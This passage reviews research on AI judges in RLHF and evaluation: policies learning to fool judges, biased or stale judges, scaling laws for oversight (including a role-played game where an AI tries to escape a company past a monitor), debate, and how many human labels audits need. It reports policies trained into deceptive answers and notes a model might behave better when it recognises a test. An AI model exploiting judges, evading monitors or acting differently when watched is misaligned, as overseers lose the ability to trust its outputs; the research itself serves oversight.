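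That judge initially accepted 16–22% of wrong answers, depending on the policy, and late in training it accepted 47–54%. The others ended up accepting 76–99%. Better judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but all of them got worse during training. Wang found no sign that the capability gap between judge and policy determined how quickly the judge was fooled. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations of judge and policy were too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policies, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy is clearly stronger. Working with larger models, Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason at length and found that the resulting answers could also deceive stronger judges.

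### How one bias spreads

A judge can mislead a policy even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge's flaws. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned never to admit ignorance, so the researchers made the judges stricter. One judge then accepted only answers it rated at least 98% likely to be right.

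That judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, and so rejected it. Among the 750 training questions, the policy correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including on questions it had never seen. It still knew most of them and got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

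To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance reversed the 12 verdicts by hand in a less strict version of the experiment and changed nothing else. The share of capitals the policy refused rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected. The policy's overall accuracy and its rate of saying "I don't know" did not reveal that a whole category was missing. An equally strict majority vote of five judges removed at least 85% of the category because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

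Isolated errors did far less damage. When a judge wrongly rewarded particular answers, only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Harm depends on whether the mistakes share a pattern that the policy can learn, so a developer who counts the mistakes in a random sample of AI labels can find reassuringly few and still miss the dozen that matter.

### Judges going out of date

An AI judge may become less reliable as the policy it judges gets stronger. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct solution from a pair of solutions to a hard mathematics problem. The training solutions came from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of the problems. On solutions from stronger models, which solved 42–50%, every judge did worse, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

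Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on those solutions in every case, by up to 7.6 points, and lost at most 3.3 points on the older solutions. Continuing to train an old judge on newer solutions also recovered much of the loss. Some judges lost more on new questions than on new models' solutions, and one lost 10.2 points on new questions. All the solutions came from models released between June 2024 and March 2025, so judges used over a longer period may lose more.

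Mathematics has answer keys, so Singh and colleagues could produce new training labels without human judgments of the solutions. In a field without answer keys, updating the judge may require more human labels, because its old labels go stale just as a reward model's do. A developer who uses a general model as the judge can switch to a newer one instead, but the newer model may have different biases.

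Adjusting a judge's instructions until it agrees with people can also create false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions developers tuned on a small subset of cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the judge and the policy unchanged, it matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full set, because the instructions had been overfitted to the subset.

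### A weak overseer and a strong opponent

Most tests so far pair a policy with a judge of similar or greater ability. The capability condition matters most when the policy is more capable than the judge, as may happen if developers use trusted older models to supervise new ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a game between players of unequal ability, in which the overseer wins if it catches the other model misbehaving and loses if the misbehaviour goes undetected.

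Each model gets one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. If the overseer's rating is E and the opponent's is F, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((F − E) / 400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). A steep line means a more capable model is much better at that role, and a flat line means extra capability makes no difference.

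The study used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the debate game, a judge tries to find the truth after two models argue opposite sides. In the code game, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In the role-played war game, an AI tries to escape from a company and a monitor tries to stop it.

Capability helped the overseer more than the opponent in every game except the code one. In that game, opponents gained more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden function that worked. They were no better at hiding the functions that did work.

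Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a total of only 51%. With the best number of steps for each game, and a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

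| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. It is far higher than the other three figures, but a player acting at random would almost never win those games. None of the four figures would be acceptable for a safety system.

These percentages don't translate directly into label accuracy. They were calculated by assuming that the trends continue beyond the models tested and that each step is independent of the last. The researchers also told the opponents to deceive, whereas a policy in RLHF gets no such instruction. However, Zhou's experiment shows that training can still produce deceptive answers. Engels and colleagues list RLHF among the more realistic settings that still need testing.

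### Helping the judge

Debate is meant to address the capability gap. A judge that cannot find the flaw in an expert's argument may still recognise it when a second expert points it out. In the version that Engels and colleagues used, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and the judge never sees the source material. Honest debaters have an advantage if false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

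The most encouraging result is that, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, debaters didn't get better at misleading the judge as they became more capable, while more capable judges got better at finding the truth. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, neither the debaters' nor the judge's capability made much difference. Within the range tested, a developer could therefore gain more by improving the judge than by guarding against persuasive debaters. Debate could still fail if the two debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, or if one side of a question were easier to argue regardless of the truth.

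Another option is to keep a person in charge and give them a model as an assistant. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a chatbot that often made mistakes. Participants either answered specialist exam questions or had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. With the chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. They could question the chatbot, rephrase their questions and notice when its answers conflicted.

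The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and five people working on each. The researchers left out one person from each group, whose unaided scores (84% and 89%) were far above the averages of the other four (57% and 49%) and higher than the model's. Excluding them was reasonable because the experiment was designed for people who knew less than the assistant, but it also shows how much can depend on who does the judging.

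In the formula for H, an assistant can make each judgement faster or more accurate, but a person still has to make it. Assisted judgement therefore saves less labour than an AI judge and is better suited to the small number of verdicts that developers most need to get right. The 2022 chatbot also had no incentive to mislead its users. An assistant that misses the same errors as the policy, or that has learned to be convincing instead of correct, might make a person's judgements less accurate.

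### The comparison with people

Defenders of AI judges make a strong argument that these judges should be compared with the tired and inconsistent people who would otherwise do the work, rather than with a perfect judge. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copying. Zhou cites research showing that both people and preference models can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, and that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators. The best judge in Soumik's comparison agreed with people on 71% of MT-Bench pairs, close to the 73% rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another. The two figures come from different tasks, but both suggest that 100% agreement is the wrong target.

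An AI judge is also much easier to test than human labellers. Running all 375 of Soumik's controlled pairs through Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost less than 40 cents, and a developer can repeat the test after every change to the instructions. Giving the same test to hundreds of contractors would be slow, and the result would be out of date once some of them left.

People's mistakes are harder for a policy to exploit directly than an AI judge's, because it can't query a person a hundred thousand times during training. It can still exploit a human bias through a reward model, as happened with length in the early summarisation work. Different people's errors may also vary more than those of models trained on the same text, but the experiments on shared error didn't compare AI panels with human ones, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

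The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one supports using AI judges only if they actually check. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the policy got wrong, yet it approved most of the wrong answers when it saw them before trying the problems itself. For this judge, solving a problem was a more reliable check than inspecting the policy's solution.

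The other condition is that the judge keeps to people's goals. Bai and colleagues argue that writing those goals as a short list of principles makes them more transparent than preference labels do. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, whereas developers often keep preference labels private, and even published labels can run to tens of thousands of choices, too many for anyone to read and summarise.

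But reading the principles only shows what the developers asked for. Yue and Vance's judge rejected the capitals of former states although nobody had told it to, so even the most careful reader of its instructions would have missed the problem. Bai and colleagues hoped that having the judge write out its reasoning would make its decisions easier to follow, but warned that automated supervision could also obscure them. To find a bias that isn't in the instructions, someone has to examine the judge's verdicts or the policy's behaviour on the category of question it affects.

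## How many human labels are still needed

Developers can measure an AI judge's bias by having people label a random sample of the answers it has judged. They can then correct the judge's overall results without anyone reading the rest. A few human labels can make a very large set of AI labels more useful, but the number of human labels still limits how precise the corrected results can be.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

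Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's answers to the old model's. An AI judge compares 100,000 pairs and picks the new model 62% of the time. People and the judge then label another 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. On these, the judge picks the new model 61% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time, so the judge seems to overstate the win rate by six points. The corrected estimate is 62 − 6, or 56%.

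With each verdict recorded as 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, the estimate is

average AI verdict on the large set + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the small set

This is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the small set is a random sample of the same kind of pair. It corrects only the average and doesn't identify which of the 100,000 verdicts were wrong.

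*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate, which measures its random error. With n human labels and an unlimited supply of AI labels, it comes to

(disagreement rate − bias²) / n

If people and the judge disagree on 20% of pairs and the bias is 0.06, the variance with 1,000 human labels is 0.000196. Without the judge, it would be 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000, or 0.000248. The AI labels therefore make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,260 would be alone.

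The developer can improve on this by giving the AI verdicts less weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with the best weighting, n human labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.35, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,550. For yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen cases, they prove that no other unbiased method does better.

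*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes a set of human labels as useful as one about 1.5 times as large.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, rearranges the relation to calculate how many expert ratings a study needs in fields such as medicine. A study that would need n* expert ratings without a judge still needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) with one. With a ρ² of 0.7, a study that would have needed 200 expert ratings needs 65 if it also has 2,000 AI ratings, and adding more AI ratings can't reduce that below 60. A judge with a ρ² of 0.1 hardly helps. A study that would have needed 100 expert ratings still needs 95 with 200 AI ratings and 92 with 400.

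The developer can save a little more by having people check more of the kinds of answer that the judge handles worst. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has a ρ² of 0.8 on half of the cases and 0.3 on the other half. The best plan uses 94 expert ratings, 33 in the first half and 61 in the second, while an even split would take about 101 by the same formula. The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and overestimating it leads to too few human ratings.

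### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that AI labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This can happen with new models, which may be better than any available judge.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes when it marks the answers. The mistakes do the least harm if they are all right answers that the judge rejects, because it then catches all 100 wrong answers. People can trust the 800 answers it accepts, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, so they still have to find out how many of the 200 are wrong. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label counts for as much as 1.8 labels would without the judge. That figure approaches 2 as both the model and the judge approach perfection.

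The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, that the developer picks cases for human labelling at random, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A developer can therefore save many more human labels when judging an answer is easier than producing one, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model.

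Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings with the leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best savings factor was below 2, often well below, except when those models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the factor approached 2 for some models but never reached it. It rose when a judge could report probabilities instead of yes or no, but remained below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

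A judge that often agrees with people may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. Uncorrected verdicts can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 scored 84% on MMLU, but rankings that used its answers as the answer key were badly distorted, because a better model lost marks whenever it was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

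Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, studied another correction, which uses human labels to estimate how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. With unlimited AI labels, the precision of the result again depends only on the human labels. In one of their examples, the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human labels.

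In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, none of seven AI judges gave a more precise result than using the same human labels directly for the evaluation. The strongest judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini improved on human labels alone. According to the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate to do so.

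This second correction has one large advantage, which is that it can survive a change in the model. Suppose the old model gets half of its answers right. The same judge passes 60% of them, and people find that it overstates accuracy by ten points. A new model gets 80% right, and the judge passes 78%. Subtracting the old ten points would give 68%, so the new model would look 12 points worse than it is. The second method instead calculates

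(0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

which is correct. But it assumes that the judge still passes 30% of wrong answers, and training against a judge can raise that figure, as it did in Zhou's experiment with school mathematics. After such training, the developer needs new human labels whichever correction it uses.

### Mixing human and AI labels in training

Evaluation produces one number, whereas training changes millions or billions of parameters. Each training step uses a batch of labelled examples to calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the parameters. A huge batch of AI labels gives a much less noisy gradient than a small batch of human labels, but that gradient may point in the wrong direction.

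Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, worked out the best way to combine the two. They measured error as the average squared distance from the gradient that unlimited human labels would give. Two quantities determine how small that error can be:

- B, the judge's bias, is the distance between the gradients that unlimited AI labels and unlimited human labels would give.
- S, the residual variance, is the variation between human-labelled examples that the AI labels on the same examples can't predict.

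Any combination that removes the judge's bias completely has an error of at least S/n, where n is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch. More AI labels can't lower this minimum, except in the unlikely case that the judge's labels predict the human gradients perfectly and S is zero. Halving the minimum takes twice as many human labels.

A developer can get below it by leaving in some of the bias. With unlimited AI labels, the smallest possible error is

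B²S / (nB² + S)

Dividing the top and bottom by B² gives

S / (n + S/B²)

This is S/n with S/B² added to the number of human labels. Unlimited AI labels are therefore worth S/B² extra human labels if the developer accepts some bias. With that many human labels alone, the random error would be as large as the judge's bias.

With S at 1 and 1,000 human labels, the floor for unbiased methods is 0.001. The best mix does better by an amount that depends on the judge:

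| Judge bias, B² | Extra human labels | Smallest error | Share of the bias left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.00091 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00050 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.00009 | 91% |

The extra labels are a gain over the best unbiased mix of human and AI labels, not over human labels alone. If the AI labels predict half of the variation in the human gradients, each human label in that mix is already worth two used alone, so the 1,100 labels in the first row would be equivalent to 2,200 human labels used alone.

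These figures describe the error in a single training step. They don't show how many labels a finished model needs, because a developer can reuse labels across steps. They may also make the judge look better than it is, because a bias that points the same way at every step accumulates, while random errors partly cancel. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant of their method that drives the remaining bias towards zero as training continues.

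### The price of removing people completely

The same formula gives the number of human labels needed to reach a target error, e:

n = S/e − S/B²

If S is 1 and B² is 0.001, a target of 0.0005 takes 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 human labels, and a target of 0.0001 takes 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. The judge saves 1,000 human labels in both cases, which is half of the labels needed without it for the first target and a tenth for the second.

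The formula gives zero human labels only when the target error is at least B², so a developer can stop collecting them only by accepting all of the judge's bias. That may be reasonable if the judge is very good or the task is unimportant. But the developer can't know B without comparing some of the judge's labels with people's, so after full decoupling nobody is measuring the error the developer has accepted.

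Frankel and colleagues' method estimates the bias during training by comparing two halves of each human-labelled batch. They tested it on a reward model built from Llama 3.2 3B, with about 78,000 preference pairs. They kept the human labels on 1% of the pairs and simulated AI labels for the rest by randomly reversing a fifth of the human labels. The method reached about 77% accuracy, against 70% for the best unbiased alternative and 64% for human labels alone.

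Random reversals are a mild test because real judges make systematic mistakes. The researchers also used real reward models as judges, with human labels for 5% of the pairs. One judge, whose labels matched human labels 74% of the time, raised accuracy from 66% to 78%. But a judge with an untrained scoring layer, whose labels matched only half the time, still raised it to 71%. Those labels should have been nearly useless, so some of the improvement probably came from the training method rather than from information in the AI labels.

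*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the unbiased approach to direct preference optimisation. Its upper bound on the policy's error includes a term that depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels. If disagreement falls from 40% to 20%, that term stays the same with half as many human labels.

Xia and colleagues tested this by reversing 40% of the labels in a set of film-review completions, then restoring the original labels for a fifth of the set. Training on the mixture without a correction produced a policy that beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. With the correction, the policy won 93.3% of the time, close to the 96.1% from training on all the original labels. The test used GPT-4o-mini in place of people, and the errors were random again, so the result is stronger evidence about the correction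 than about real judges.

### Sending likely mistakes to people

In the methods so far, people label random examples. *RLTHF* describes a way to focus their labelling on the examples that the AI probably mislabelled.

First, GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A negative difference means the reward model scores the rejected answer higher despite being trained on the opposite label, so the label may be wrong.

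The method reverses the most suspicious labels automatically and sends the next most suspicious to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more influence, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The new model produces a new list of suspicious pairs, and the cycle repeats. The researchers ran it on a quarter of each dataset, with people labelling about 1% of the full dataset in each round.

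On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.7%, and the reward model reached 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs (about 9,700). On OpenAI's summarisation dataset, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% (about 6,500). Policies trained on the results beat the starting model 58.1% of the time for Anthropic's dataset and 62.3% for OpenAI's, compared with 52.5% and 59.8% when the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs. In a separate test that began with a weaker AI labeller, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at about 76%, compared with 88% when people took part.

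The 6–7% share probably understates the human work. The experiment used no new human labelling. Its "human" labels came from the existing datasets, with the disputed ones reversed as in the test described earlier. The reversal made the labels more consistent with what a reward model can learn, and so easier for another reward model to match. Real labellers would add their own mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that the method selects.

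A more basic weakness of selective review is that it can miss a mistake the judge makes every time, because it finds labels that don't fit the judge's usual pattern. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to do the same and give those pairs a large positive difference, so nobody will review them. The judge that rejected the capitals of former states made this kind of consistent mistake.

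The selected pairs also can't be used to estimate how often the judge is wrong overall, because the method picks pairs the judge probably got wrong. A sensible developer would have people review both the selected pairs, to improve the training data with few human labels, and a random sample, to measure the errors that remain.

Companies that use AI agents for professional work can send doubtful cases to people in a similar way. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records. Without help, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet's. Two judges or agents with similar accuracy can therefore need different amounts of human work.

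Here the human effort grows with the number of cases, because the aim is to catch individual mistakes rather than estimate their average. A hospital group with a million such cases would need about 300,000 to 390,000 human reviews. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells human labelling, and their figures come from one kind of task.

### How large an audit has to be

A random audit asks people to label some of the answers that the AI judge has already labelled, and counts how often the two disagree. The number of labels needed for a margin of error d is

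n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the disagreement rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the judge and people disagree on about 20% of answers, estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes

3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

labels. The number of AI labels doesn't appear in the formula. An audit of 1,540 is as precise for ten million AI labels as for a hundred thousand. (It can be a little smaller if there are only a few thousand AI labels in total.) Precision is expensive, though. A margin of five points takes about 250 labels, and a margin of one point takes over 6,100.

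The same labels can correct the judge's average, and the correction stays valid even with a poor judge if the labelled cases are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in simulations with 10,000 cases, of which humans labelled 5%, 10% or 15% (500 to 1,500 labels). The estimates stayed valid when the judges were biased, and even when all of them failed together on about 8% of cases, though bad judges made the estimates less precise.

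Human effort then grows with the number of audits. A developer needs one for each task area and each version of the policy, and a new one whenever the judge or its instructions change. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that filling a judge's instructions with mostly positive examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another.

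A developer that covers ten task areas and releases four versions a year would need 40 audits and 61,600 labels. At two minutes per label, that is about 2,050 hours, or one person's working year. The audits would take no longer if the developer used AI to judge a hundred times as many answers.

Audits take more time when the tasks are longer. If each judgement takes 2.7 hours, as in the earlier example of a 27-hour task, the same audits take about 166,000 hours, which is full-time work for around 80 people.

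Reading the disagreements matters as well as counting them. The judge that rejected the capitals of former states did so on about 1.5% of the training questions, less than a two-point margin. At that rate, an audit of 1,540 answers would contain about 23 such mistakes, enough for someone reading them to notice a pattern that the total alone would not reveal.

### What an audit can't catch

Random audits are poor at finding rare, severe failures. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 1,540 answers rules out only failure rates above about 0.2%. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, an audit of that size has a 1.5% chance of including at least one dangerous answer, yet ten million answers would include about 100 of them.

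An AI judge can help by searching all the answers. Suppose 100 of ten million answers are dangerous, and the judge flags one answer in a thousand and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. People would then read 10,000 flagged answers and find 90 of the 100. This would be very useful, but the number of answers to read would still grow with use, and the ten missed cases would be scattered among nearly ten million answers that nobody reads. The 90% catch rate would also be hard to verify. A developer could plant dangerous answers to measure it, but planted cases may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones.

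All these methods also treat human labels as correct. Suppose a labeller is right 84% of the time, the rough estimate for InstructGPT's labellers, and an AI judge is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 19% of yes-or-no questions, and the labeller will be wrong in most of those cases.

Correcting the judge can then make the result worse. If 80% of a model's answers are right, this judge's labels will give an estimate of about 77%. The labeller's will give about 70%, and the correction will lower the judge's estimate to match. As judges improve, the people who audit them have to be more accurate. Dorner and colleagues similarly note that crowdworkers' labels are worth little compared with correct labels if the crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model they evaluate.

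More careful labelling can reduce mistakes, but some questions have no clear answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and AI together to label preferences, reports repeatedly finding pairs of responses between which even trained annotators couldn't choose confidently. It also notes that its annotators weren't experts in every kind of mathematics and programming problem. The resulting labels matched the original human ones on 87% of objective tasks but only 77% of subjective ones. On subjective tasks, some disagreement may remain no matter how good the judge is, and an audit has no obvious way to distinguish it from bias.

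Reviewers who defer to the AI judge cause the opposite problem by making it look better than it is. If the true disagreement rate is 20% but reviewers accept the AI's verdict half the time, the audit will find 10%. Adding more reviewers with the same habit won't help. The developer can hide the AI's verdict until people have recorded their own, and occasionally show them a verdict known to be wrong. Hiding the AI's verdict has a drawback, since people may judge difficult work better with an AI assistant, as they did in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

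Labellers who secretly ask a chatbot for the answer do similar damage, and many Mechanical Turk workers were already using language models for their tasks in 2023. If a third of the "human" labels come from a model that always agrees with the judge, a true disagreement rate of 20% appears as about 13%.

The arithmetic is valid only if the audited answers are typical, but a model that recognises a test could answer more carefully during the test than elsewhere. The best protection is to sample from answers the model has already given to real users, because nothing marked them for audit when the model wrote them. Developers can't do this before release. It also doesn't help with situations that are too dangerous to wait for. Developers have to stage these, and a capable model may recognise that they are staged.
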